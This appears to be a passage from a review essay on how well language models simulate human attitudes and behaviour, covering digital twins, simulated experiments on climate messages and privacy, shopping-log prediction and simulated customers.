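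Nine models predicted the answers from people's demographics, experience with AI, stated privacy attitudes, or combinations of these. All three kinds of information helped, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched only 40.4 per cent of the answers. Larger models, more reasoning and instructions to apply established theories of privacy made little difference. The models had the most difficulty predicting the answers of people with a lot of experience of AI and chatbots.

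The scoring makes 40.4 per cent look somewhat worse than it is. Four of the studies used four- or five-point scales, and only an exact match was correct. If someone answered that she "usually" shares her phone number, predicting "often" counted as just as wrong as predicting that she never does. The remaining study used a scale from 0 to 100, and predictions had to be within 15 points. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time on a five-point scale. The benchmark uses only one answer from each person to each question, so it does not show how often people would give the same answer again. The 40.4 per cent therefore cannot be compared directly with the 72.8 per cent in the study by Park and colleagues.

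Stated privacy attitudes were often not the best predictor, contrary to what Flemings and Annavaram expected. They interpret this as a difference between attitudes and actual behaviour, but they measured behaviour largely by asking more questions, and did not observe what anyone typed into a chatbot. In one study, people reported how often they shared details such as their name, email address or phone number with a chatbot. In another, people rated their agreement with statements about privacy.

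The result therefore mainly shows that a general self-report can be a poor guide to a more specific one, as the theory of planned behaviour predicts. Even a specific answer, such as how often someone says she shares her phone number with a chatbot, could differ from her chat history.

### Distortions in other digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job. The prompt for each twin contained one person's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality and cognitive tests. The average correlation between the twins and the people they represented was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for twins given only demographics. The extra information barely improved accuracy, which measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's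 own. Average accuracy was 74.8 per cent with the full prompt, 74.6 per cent with only demographics and 62.9 per cent for random answers.

Peng and colleagues use two people to illustrate how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. One rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7, and the other at 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given more information might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are wrong by one point, but the better-informed twins put the two people in the right order. That would help a company contact the customers most likely to buy a product, but not predict how much each of them will spend.

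Some of the distortions matter particularly for predicting behaviour. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of 164 outcomes, so unusual responses were too rare. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.25 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.18 from the model's answers when given no personal information and 0.13 from its answers when given only demographics.

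Unlike the people they represented, the twins also answered almost perfectly when questions had a right answer, as in a study of fees and surcharges. A twin might therefore go elsewhere to avoid a surcharge that the real shopper has never heard of. The twins were also more likely than people to choose what they watched online in order to influence later recommendations.

The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the famous result from its training data. A company that validated its twins on classic experiments could therefore trust them too much when predicting responses to a new product or form.

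Predictions were also weaker on subjects where people might want to make a good impression, and the twins tended to give more socially desirable answers. For example, they reported less use of services such as Netflix and TikTok than the real participants did. People's own accounts are often flattering already, so such twins could add to that bias. However, many of the 164 outcomes were attitudes or stated intentions, so most of the study compares simulated self-reports with real ones.

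In the study by Park and colleagues, richer prompts overcame one of these distortions on survey questions. With the combined prompt, simulated people gave the same answer as the real person 73 per cent of the time, and the same answer as a model with no personal information 64 per cent of the time. With demographics alone, the figures were 61 and 75 per cent. The newer model may partly explain this, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none made the twins much better. The kind of question probably matters too, because the prompt includes survey answers similar to one about gun laws but may contain nothing similar to the choices in a new experiment.

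### How much a self-report can predict

Even a perfect model would make errors, because people who give identical self-reports can behave differently. Let S be the self-report and B the behaviour. E[B|S] is then the average behaviour of everyone who gave the report S, and the variance of behaviour has two parts:

Var(B) = Var(E[B|S]) + E[Var(B|S)]

Var(E[B|S]) is the variation between people with different reports, and E[Var(B|S)] is the variation among people with the same report. A method that receives only the report has no basis for distinguishing people whose reports are identical. The largest share of the variance it can explain is therefore:

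Var(E[B|S]) / Var(B)

A language model's general knowledge may help it estimate E[B|S], but cannot raise this limit. However much the model has learned about exercise, it cannot predict which of two women with the same report will go to the gym.

Intention alone gives a low limit. In the invented group of 100 people, half of the 80 who intended to exercise did so, as did a tenth of the other 20, and the overall rate was 0.42. If B is 1 for people who exercised and 0 for everyone else:

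Var(E[B|S]) = 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.42)² + 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.42)² ≈ 0.026

Var(B) = 0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.244

The limit is about 10 per cent. The same calculation with Rhodes and de Bruijn's real exercise data gives about 15 per cent. For intentions on a graded scale, the squared correlation gives only a minimum, because a curved relationship might explain more than a straight line does. The 17 per cent that Yang, Li and Liu found for exercise is one such minimum.

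Adding information can raise the limit and never lowers it. Suppose that 40 of the 80 people who intended to exercise had done so regularly the month before, and that 32 of them exercised again. Of the other 40 intenders, only 8 did. The totals are the same as before, but the limit rises from 10 to 40 per cent:

Var(E[B|S]) = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.42)² + 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.42)² + 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.42)² ≈ 0.098

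If a forecaster predicts that only the 40 regular exercisers who intend to act will do so, the prediction is right for 82 of the 100 people, compared with 58 when the forecaster knows only their intentions.

A longer self-report raises the limit only if the extra material helps distinguish people who will act from those who will not. In the paid games, one earlier choice in the same game explained about 19 per cent of the variance in the later choice (0.44 squared), while the interviews and surveys together explained about 1 per cent. That 1 per cent is only what Opus 5.5 extracted, and a better method might find more in the same reports.

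Retest consistency gives a rough idea of how much more self-reports could predict. If each choice reflects a stable tendency plus chance variation that is unrelated between the two sessions, the retest correlation of 0.44 is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people. If self-reports can predict only those differences, their limit for the games is somewhere between 1 and 44 per cent of the variance. The upper figure could be too high, since some people may have repeated their first choice because they remembered it.

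People's own consistency is a useful benchmark, but a simulation can in principle exceed it. Predictions based on each person's exact stable tendency would have a correlation of about 0.66 with a single choice (the square root of the retest correlation, 0.44). They would be more accurate than predictions based on the person's earlier choice, because that choice includes chance variation of its own. A simulation result above the retest correlation is therefore not necessarily due to an error or leaked answers.

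To come close to the limit, a simulation must also forecast probabilities rather than act out one realistic life for each person. If it drew one outcome at random for each person in the invented group, using the right probabilities, it would be correct for only 56 of the 100 people on average, fewer than the 58 it would get right by predicting that nobody exercises. Averaging many runs would recover the probabilities, but only if the runs varied as much as they should. When Park and colleagues ran their interview simulations a second time, the simulated people repeated 89 per cent of their choices in the games, far more than the real participants did.

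## Simulated experiments and the link between attitude and action

A health agency choosing between two leaflets needs to know how much each would increase exercise on average, not which individuals will exercise. A simulation that predicts individuals poorly could still estimate the average increase correctly if its errors were the same with and without the leaflet.

### Matching answers and matching effects

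In a simulated experiment, a researcher gives a model the profiles of many people, real or invented. For some of them, the prompt also contains an intervention, such as the text of a leaflet. The model answers as each person, and the simulated treatment effect is the difference between the average answers with and without the intervention.

Suppose that in a real experiment people exercise 2.0 times a week without a leaflet and 2.3 times with it, so the effect is 0.3 sessions. One simulation gives 3.0 and 3.3. It overestimates everyone's exercise by a whole session but gets the effect exactly right. Another gives 2.0 and 2.0. Its averages are almost perfect, but it wrongly implies that the leaflet is useless. The error in the effect depends only on how the errors differ between the groups:

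Error in the effect = error in the treated average − error in the control average

For the first simulation this is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and for the second it is −0.3 − 0 = −0.3. Checking how closely simulated answers resemble real ones can therefore favour the wrong simulation. Such checks are common because they don't require a real experiment.

### Climate messages in 62 countries

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy in the same simulations. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. In one intervention, people were told that 99 per cent of climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, mainly because of human activity. In another, they were asked to write a letter to themselves from the future.

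GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated every participant. Each participant's profile included age, gender, country, education, household appliances, political views and the person's estimate of how many climate scientists agree.

The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and one action. For the action, participants could search pages of numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed led to the planting of a tree, up to eight trees. Completing all eight pages took more patience than clicking to state a belief. Li and Ji converted all three outcomes to a scale from 0 to 100, so each tree is worth 12.5 points.

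The table compares the three language models with two conventional statistical models. The errors are in points, and each range runs from the best model to the worst.

| Outcome | Individual error, language models | Individual error, statistical models | Error in treatment effect, language models | Error in treatment effect, statistical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 16.0–18.0 | 15.3–15.4 | 6.5–12.5 | 3.0 |
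| Policy support | 15.2–17.2 | 13.9–14.1 | 3.3–6.5 | 2.9 |
| Action | 40.7–43.2 | 39.7–41.5 | 8.4–16.4 | 7.0–7.2 |

The language models predicted individuals' outcomes nearly as well as the statistical models did, but their errors in estimating treatment effects were about twice as large overall. Action was the hardest outcome to predict for individuals. It also had the largest errors in treatment effects for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, though Claude's error was larger for belief than for action.

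The comparison gives the statistical models an advantage, because they were trained on the real outcomes of other people in the same experiment, including people who had received the interventions. Nobody has that information before running an experiment. A forecast that no intervention has any effect would also be a useful baseline, because it needs no data.

Some of the error also comes from noise in the real results. On average, only about 80 people in each country received each intervention, and the number of trees varied greatly from person to person. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect on action would therefore miss the measured effect by roughly 5 points.

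Li and Ji also tested the effect of choosing a prompt by how realistic its answers are. Using only the control group, they picked a prompt that added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. In the full test, this prompt reduced individual errors in all three models but increased the error in treatment effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's simulated action, the treatment-effect error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

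Greater realism does not always make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. In a second experiment, covering 12 countries, the six examples reduced the individual error from 28.1 to 21.1 points and the error in treatment effects from 26.5 to 19.3. Across the 62 countries of the main experiment, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.10), although noise in the country results could hide a stronger relationship.

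### When simulated belief predicts action too well

The simulations also exaggerated the link between attitude and action. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and trees planted was 0.11, so belief explained about 1 per cent of the variance in action. In the data simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.49 with the six examples.

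The correlation reached 0.75, accounting for 56 per cent of the variance, when the model first reasoned from value-belief-norm theory. In this theory, people's values shape their beliefs about the environment, which create a sense of personal obligation that leads to action. The researchers had the model simulate belief and action separately, so it was not simply matching an action to a belief it had just stated.

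Li and Ji relate the weak link between belief and tree planting in humans to the intention–behaviour gap, but belief in climate change is a general attitude, not an intention to plant trees. The theory of planned behaviour would also predict a weak link between such an attitude and one specific act.

Part of the exaggeration could arise in any forecast based on limited information. Suppose that political views explain 10 per cent of the variance in belief and 10 per cent of the variance in tree planting, and that nothing else connects the two. Among real people, the correlation between belief and planting would be 0.10. A forecaster who knew only people's politics would use it to predict both, so the two sets of forecasts would have a correlation of 1. Li and Ji ran the models at a temperature of 0, which produces something close to one best guess per profile. The simulated correlation should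 therefore be higher than the real one even if the forecasts are good.

This cannot account for the increase from 0.39 to 0.75, because both prompts used the same profiles. The theory must have strengthened the link. Whatever its cause, the exaggeration would lead anyone who treated the simulated people as ordinary survey data to overestimate how many more trees people plant when they believe more strongly in climate change.

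Li and Ji suggest that the models infer behaviour partly from attitudes. They investigated this by rewriting three of the interventions and running them through GPT-4o-mini. In one version, 99 per cent of scientists attributed climate change mainly to natural cycles instead of human activity. This reduced the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7. The same reversal changed the result for action by only 1.3 points, while removing the persuasive content changed it by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. If simulated action simply followed simulated belief, it should have changed in the same direction as belief each time.

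Instructions meant to weaken the link between attitude and action did not reliably reduce the model's error. Telling the model to infer views and everyday behaviour separately increased the error in its estimates of the effect on action by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three interventions tested. Telling it that behaviour often changes less or more slowly than views, because of habit, cost and social context, reduced the error by 2.1 points for the message about scientific agreement and made almost no difference for a message about changing social norms. The same instruction increased the error by 8.1 points for the letter from the future, because the model had already underestimated that letter's effect.

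The theory-based prompt produced the tightest link between belief and action, yet it also had the lowest overall error in treatment effects. Its error was 5.4 to 5.8 points across the three models, compared with 8.7 to 9.4 for the basic prompt. Its error was also lowest in both additional experiments that Li and Ji used to check their results.

These findings are compatible because the correlation describes how people differ, while the treatment effect describes how far the average moves. A simulation could have the strongest believers plant nearly all the trees and still estimate the effect of a message correctly. The theory-based prompt may have done well because the model first inferred people's values from their profiles and then reacted less to the intervention. That would reduce the error if the real effects were small, even if the model understood behaviour no better. The study therefore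 shows that these models overstate the link between attitude and action, but not that this causes their errors in treatment effects.

Current models may make larger or smaller errors. All three models tested were lightweight versions, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024. The study also covered only climate change, where attitudes and behaviour may differ more than usual.

### Scores for simulated privacy behaviour

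*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on published findings about security and privacy. Its benchmark, SP-ABCBench, compares groups, whereas PrivacySim compares individuals. Of the benchmark's 30 tests, 4 cover attitudes, 11 cover behaviour, and 15 cover relationships such as the correlation between two questionnaires.

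The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 scored lowest, below two smaller versions of the same model. Across models and personas, the average was 66 for attitudes and 56 for behaviour, but the benchmark scores the two differently, so the gap does not show that attitudes are easier to simulate.

Models make hypothetical choices in the behaviour tests. In one test, the simulated person has an untraceable $10 gift card and may exchange it for a $12 card that links purchases to their name. The model answers by choosing a numbered option.

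To score a behaviour test, the researchers compare how often simulated people do something in two conditions. If 70 per cent disclose sensitive information in a casual online quiz and 50 per cent do so in a formal survey, the ratio is 1.4. For ratios from 1 to 100, the score is:

Score = 50 + 50 × ln(ratio) / ln(100)

This formula does not include the size of the effect in real people. If the real ratio were 1.4, a simulation that reproduced it exactly would score 54, while one that exaggerated it to 63 would score 95.

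In the benchmark's most impressive result, Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests after telling the models to act like ordinary people, who make quick judgements and weigh privacy against convenience, effort and trust. Under the formula, such scores mean that simulated people did something at least 63 times as often in one condition as in the other. This shows that the effect had the right direction, but not that its size was realistic. On average, the instruction raised behaviour scores by only about 3 points. The highest score the researchers link to a particular test, 96.7, was for relationships between questionnaire measures of privacy concern, trust, risk and intention.

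In one test, simulated people signed up to a website with or without a link to a privacy policy. When their personas described their general attitudes to security and privacy, 99 or 100 out of 100 gave false or partial details whether or not the link was there. When the personas described how they behaved in that kind of situation, all 100 gave false or partial details without the link, but only 21 did with it. A model can therefore apply the general attitudes in a persona prompt regardless of circumstances. However, a persona that describes the behaviour being tested may give away much of the answer.

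The instruction to weigh costs and benefits also made the simulated attitudes less realistic, lowering those scores by about 2 points on average. One simulated person had fully agreed that they were extremely motivated to keep their accounts safe. With the instruction, the same person chose the middle of the scale and mentioned convenience. Real people tend to give the more idealistic answer in a questionnaire, so a prompt that makes simulated people's choices more realistic may make their self-descriptions less so.

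### From the right belief to the wrong result

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, published in November, explain how a model can understand people's beliefs and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. An intervention changes people's circumstances and beliefs, they act on those beliefs, and their actions combine into a result for the group. The share of people who take an action depends on how common each belief is and on how people with that belief behave:

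P(action) = sum over all beliefs of P(belief) × P(action given that belief)

In their example, an intervention raises the probability that someone believes cooperation is beneficial from 1/4 to 3/4. People cooperate only if they believe it is beneficial, but the model always cooperates.

| | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe that cooperation pays (people and model) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
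| People who cooperate | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4 | 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Simulated people who cooperate | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1 = 1 | 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

A questionnaire about beliefs would show no difference between the people and the simulation, but the simulated intervention appears to have no effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model might always cooperate because of its assistant training. Something similar happened when Park and colleagues tested demographic prompts in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

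Li and Ji found that their simulated people's actions were too closely related to their beliefs, but in this example the actions do not depend on beliefs at all. Correcting a simulation by weakening the link between belief and action everywhere would therefore make some cases worse.

Interaction between people can cause further errors in a simulation, even if each simulated person acts as often as the real one. In another example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats their choice. If the second player can't see that choice, they repeat their own, and the two match half the time. If the second player can see it, a real person copies it and the two always match, but a simulated player chooses the opposite and they never match. Each player still chooses 0 and 1 equally often in every case. Showing the first player's choice therefore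 raises the rate of matching by 1/2 among people and lowers it by 1/2 in the simulation.

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 30 tasks from classic social science studies. Eight models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, first predicted whether an intervention would increase or decrease an outcome. The models then played the participants, and the researchers calculated the effect from what the simulated participants did. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so random guessing scores about 0.

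GLM-5.3 scored highest both at predicting results directly and at simulating participants. Its direct predictions were right 92 per cent of the time and wrong 7 per cent, for a score of 0.85. When it simulated the participants, the effect had the right direction in 66 per cent of cases, the wrong direction in 21 per cent, and was absent in the rest, for a score of 0.45. All eight models scored lower when simulating than when predicting, and the other seven scored between 0.14 and 0.31 in simulation.

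Adding GLM-5.3's own prediction to the prompt raised its simulation score to 0.52, but the increase could be due to chance. Rewording the general role-play instruction had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.22 to 0.59. That range is almost as wide as the gap between GLM-5.3's prediction and its simulation, so one badly worded sentence could explain much of a poor result.

Memory may also explain part of the gap. A model asked to predict the result of a famous experiment can recall it, but that result doesn't specify how each simulated participant should respond. The scoring is also strict, because almost any difference between the conditions counts as an effect, and a tiny difference caused by chance can count as a reversal.

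Simulations did worse when more steps separated the intervention from the outcome, as the theory predicts. But the tasks with the most steps also involved strategic expectations or changes over generations, which may be hard to simulate for other reasons. The benchmark also did not compare the simulated participants' beliefs with those of real people at each step, so it cannot show whether a failure began with a wrong belief, a wrong action or an unrealistic interaction.

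### Experiments that models predict well

The strongest evidence for simulated experiments comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They then had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in each condition and calculated the simulated effects from its answers.

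The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results.

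All 70 were survey experiments, in which people typically read something and then answer questions. The result is therefore mainly evidence about changes in what people say, and much weaker evidence about changes in what they do. It does not conflict with the large errors that Li and Ji found for tree planting.

The simulations also overestimated the effects, as Park and colleagues found with theirs. The economist Steve Bickley estimates that the predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones. This can happen even when the correlation is high. If the health agency's simulation predicted that one leaflet would increase exercise by 4 per cent and the other by 2 per cent, when the true figures were 2 and 1, the agency would still choose the better leaflet. But if a leaflet had to achieve 1.5 per cent to be worth printing, the agency would wrongly conclude that the weaker one was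 worth printing too. It could correct for this by halving all the predictions, provided that the exaggeration was similar in earlier experiments on the same kind of outcome.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the method on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which each compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Simulations can therefore help researchers decide which interventions to test, even when they cannot replace those tests.

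*The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated interviews, cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a leaflet works for young people but not for older ones. The paper also cites a study that predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78 per cent accuracy. This result is more relevant to action because field experiments take place in ordinary life and often record real behaviour. However, the work of Zheng and colleagues suggests that a model may predict an experiment's result correctly and still simulate its participants badly.

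### Agents that reason like players

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, simulated choices more successfully by giving the model ways of reasoning instead of personal details. They started with a game in which each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects this asks for 19, and someone who thinks one step further asks for 18.

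The researchers wrote prompts for these different depths of reasoning. They looked for the mixture of simulated players that best reproduced a set of fewer than 200 real choices, then checked it on variants of the game. The check was needed because a prompt can fit one set of results for the wrong reason. An instruction to offer between $6 and $9, for example, might match how people divide $20 but would make no sense with only $5. Personas based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched one version of the game but failed on others.

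In four new games with different ranges of numbers, the chosen mixture's prediction error was 53 to 73 per cent lower than that of GPT-4o without special instructions. For a larger test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games that varied the available choices, the bonus and how players received money. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, the mixture gave the choices people actually made 3.41 times as much probability as the uninstructed model did, and 2.44 times as much as game theory's equilibrium prediction, which assumes that each player responds in the best way to the other.

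The 2026 version by Manning and Horton also compares the simulated players with a harder benchmark, a standard cognitive hierarchy model in which players think different numbers of steps ahead. The simulated players predicted people's first choices better than this model too, so their advantage does not depend only on comparison with unrealistically rational players.

Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company whose software runs AI simulations. However, they preregistered the experiments and sampled the games at random, so they are unlikely to have selected favourable examples. The random sample also supports conclusions about the other games in the set, though not about behaviour as different as exercise or voting.

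In Zheng and colleagues' terms, Manning and Horton improved the rule that turns a situation into an action. They fitted it to real choices, whereas Park and colleagues' interviews mostly described people's lives and opinions. Manning and Horton's method predicts how a group's choices will be distributed, but not which player will make which choice. It also requires recorded choices from a sufficiently similar situation, so survey answers alone would not be enough for such a simulation.

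## Language models tested on recorded human behaviour

Manning and Horton could fit their simulated players to real choices from a similar game, but for most everyday behaviour, a language model has only what people have written about it. The main exceptions are acts of writing, such as posting on a forum or typing a search.

This is why Kang and colleagues recommend asking simulated people what they have just done instead of what they will do. They did not test this proposal, and evidence from people gives some reason to doubt it. In the Wisconsin voting study, respondents were about as accurate in predicting whether they would vote as in recalling whether they had voted before, although the comparison is rough because the elections differed. Written accounts may also be selective, since someone who finishes a run has more reason to post about it than someone who stays at home. A direct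 test would put both questions to simulations of people whose behaviour is on record and check which answers matched the record more closely.

The limits of text may also explain why simulated people are too consistent. Kang and colleagues report that personality traits correlate more strongly in simulated people than in real ones. They suggest that a model can easily learn how common a word is, but needs much rarer text to learn how several traits go together in one person. Similarly, to learn how weakly attitudes and actions are linked, a model may need many texts in which the same person states an attitude and truthfully reports an act. This could be one reason Li and Ji's simulated people planted trees so closely in line with their beliefs.

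### A customer's next click

Logs from online shops avoid the problem because they record behaviour directly, as clicks and searches. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 shopping sessions on Amazon.com, containing 230,965 actions by 3,526 customers who had agreed to the data collection. Each session began with a search and ended when the customer either bought something (4,432 sessions) or closed the window (27,433).

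At each step, a model received a simplified text version of the page, along with the earlier pages and actions in the session. It had to produce the customer's next action, which could be a click, a search or leaving the site. An action counted as correct only if it matched the customer's exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed. The researchers separately tested whether the models could predict whether a session would end in a purchase.

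| Model | Next action correct | Purchase or exit (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompted | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on customers' actions | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and generated reasons | 17.3% | 33.9% |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted purchases that really happened with the share of real purchases that the model predicted. Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because predicting that nobody ever buys anything would be right for 86 per cent of sessions. The opposite rule, predicting a purchase every time, would catch every purchase but be right for only 13.9 per cent of sessions:

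F1 = 2 × 0.139 × 1 / (0.139 + 1) ≈ 0.24

If the test sessions contained the same share of purchases as the whole dataset, this crude rule would have beaten DeepSeek-R1, the best of the prompted models. Only fine-tuned models did better than the rule.

The prompted models bought too often and left too rarely. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because developers optimise models to complete tasks, which in shopping means buying something. Surveys of purchase intentions also overestimate sales, but there the respondent may sincerely plan to buy a product and later change her mind. The models bought when the customer's clicks gave little sign that she would.

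Customers made 2.82 searches per session on average and rarely used filters, while prompted models used filters too much and tended to stay with their first search. One customer who had typed "tee conector" corrected the spelling and searched again. The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the corrected search, but Claude clicked on a product from the misspelled one.

Fine-tuning on recorded behaviour therefore let a small model outperform much larger ones. The researchers withheld the test sessions from training, but they describe the split only by session, so the model may have seen other sessions by the same customers. They found a similar pattern in a second dataset, OPeRA, which has 692 sessions by 51 people. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 21.3 per cent of its actions, and the fine-tuned Qwen model with generated reasons predicted 35.1 per cent.

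Current models are much better at completing tasks than any of these models, but that may not help them predict when a customer will give up.

### Near misses and missing reasons

Exact matching treats all errors alike. A model that clicks on a nearly identical shirt from another seller gets the same score as one that closes the window. Which of the two shirts it clicks on hardly matters to a website forecasting its traffic, but it matters a great deal to the seller. Lu and colleagues propose giving partial credit for equivalent actions and more weight to important ones, such as purchases. Some clicks are almost random, and the same customer might not repeat them. The study has no measure of this test–retest consistency, so nobody knows how close 17 per cent is to the best possible score.

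The logs do not record why customers acted as they did. Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible reason for each action, such as wanting comfortable clothes with good reviews. Training on these reasons improved the predictions, but the researchers did not intend the reasons to reproduce what customers were thinking. A customer may have closed the browser window because the price was too high, because she had found the product in a local shop, or because someone was at the door. A discount might have changed her decision only in the first case. The models also received no product pictures, though pictures could have influenced many of the customers' choices.

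In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) tried to represent some of the steps that lead to an action. Their system has separate modules for what a simulated computer user notices, remembers and intends, and it tracks states such as frustration. It exactly matched 59.8 per cent of 1,208 recorded actions in 100 desktop tasks. GPT-5.4, the model underlying the system, matched 53.7 per cent when the researchers simply prompted it to act as a user. These figures are not comparable with those for shopping, because the desktop users were carrying out set tasks and the models could see the screen.

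The simulated feelings explained behaviour less well. Chi and colleagues compared them with ratings by 42 people of their frustration, effort and other states while working. The relationships between these states ranked in much the same order of strength in the simulation as in people (rank correlation 0.86), but the simulation did not accurately reproduce how strongly the states were related to behaviour.

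### Simulated customers who are too helpful

Developers also use simulated people to test AI agents that deal with customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic such tests are in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

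The simulated customers were too polite and gave too much information. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for people, and only 1.0 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. Simulated customers often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, whereas a person might only ask for help with a return. They also tended to try another approach politely when people would have complained.

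This made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with human customers, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent. The simulators also judged the agent leniently. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the conversations more favourably than people did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

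Assistant training is a likely cause of the excessive helpfulness. Kang and colleagues compared models before and after this training in a travel-planning task. On average, the models with assistant training mentioned between 2.8 and 6.6 of their preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and between 0.9 and 1.2 for the models without it. The figures for the assistant-trained models are somewhat too high because these models repeated the wording of their instructions, which made their preferences easier to detect.

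When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like a real customer in a small test, some features of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human participants were also acting, with no real flight or money at stake, so genuine customers may be even less patient than they were.

### Imagining behaviour and doing it

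In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) examined whether people predict behaviour any better than language models when given the same information. They used data from four earlier studies of digital health programs. In three of the studies, the program helped people prepare to quit smoking. In the fourth, it gave people small challenges to improve their mental well-being.

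The researchers gave five open-weight models a few facts about an imaginary user, such as how important quitting was to her and how confident she felt. They also told the models what the program did next, for example whether it sent her a message from a human coach. The models then predicted how much effort she would put into her next activity and how her motivation or confidence would change. A group of students and other volunteers made the same predictions.

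The best models generally did about as well as the human raters, except in two of the four studies, where the raters predicted changes in users' states better than every model. Estimates based on between 40 and 200 real records for each action of the program were more accurate than those from any model or the raters.

Albers and colleagues therefore suggest that the remaining error comes from a gap between imagining behaviour and actually doing it, and is not peculiar to language models. Some raters attributed their errors to knowing too little about the people in the scenarios. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers compared average predictions with average results for each type of user, and a forecaster can get an average right without knowing any of the individuals. The models and raters must therefore have misjudged how such users typically respond, though not necessarily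 for the same reasons.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of real data, because the 40 to 200 records came from the same dataset that the researchers used as the correct answer. The outcomes were also mostly self-reports, since users in the three smoking studies rated their own effort from 0 to 10 and only the well-being study used completed challenges. The raters were predicting what strangers would do, so the results do not show that the same gap explains people's errors about their own behaviour.

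The models' predictions could still help a new program that has no users yet. In tests on simulated users built from the real data, programs that had learned from the predictions did better than both random choices and the worst choices. But developers would soon want to replace the predictions with real data, since a few hundred real records are enough to improve on them.

### Models trained on people's choices

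Researchers can also train a model on human choices from many experiments. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* describes Centaur, which a team led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. The team reports that Centaur can also predict choices in situations it has never encountered. When it predicts a participant's next choice, its prompt includes that person's earlier choices in the experiment, so it has a record of past behaviour, unlike a digital twin built from an interview.

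In one of the experiments, the two-step task, participants choose between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second choice, and some second choices pay more than others. Some people plan ahead by considering where each first option usually leads, while others repeat whatever paid last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a critique of the model, reports an average error of 0.51 for Centaur on a measure based on the probability it assigned to each choice that people made. That is equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 60 per cent each time, whereas tossing a coin would give it 50 per cent and score 0.69.

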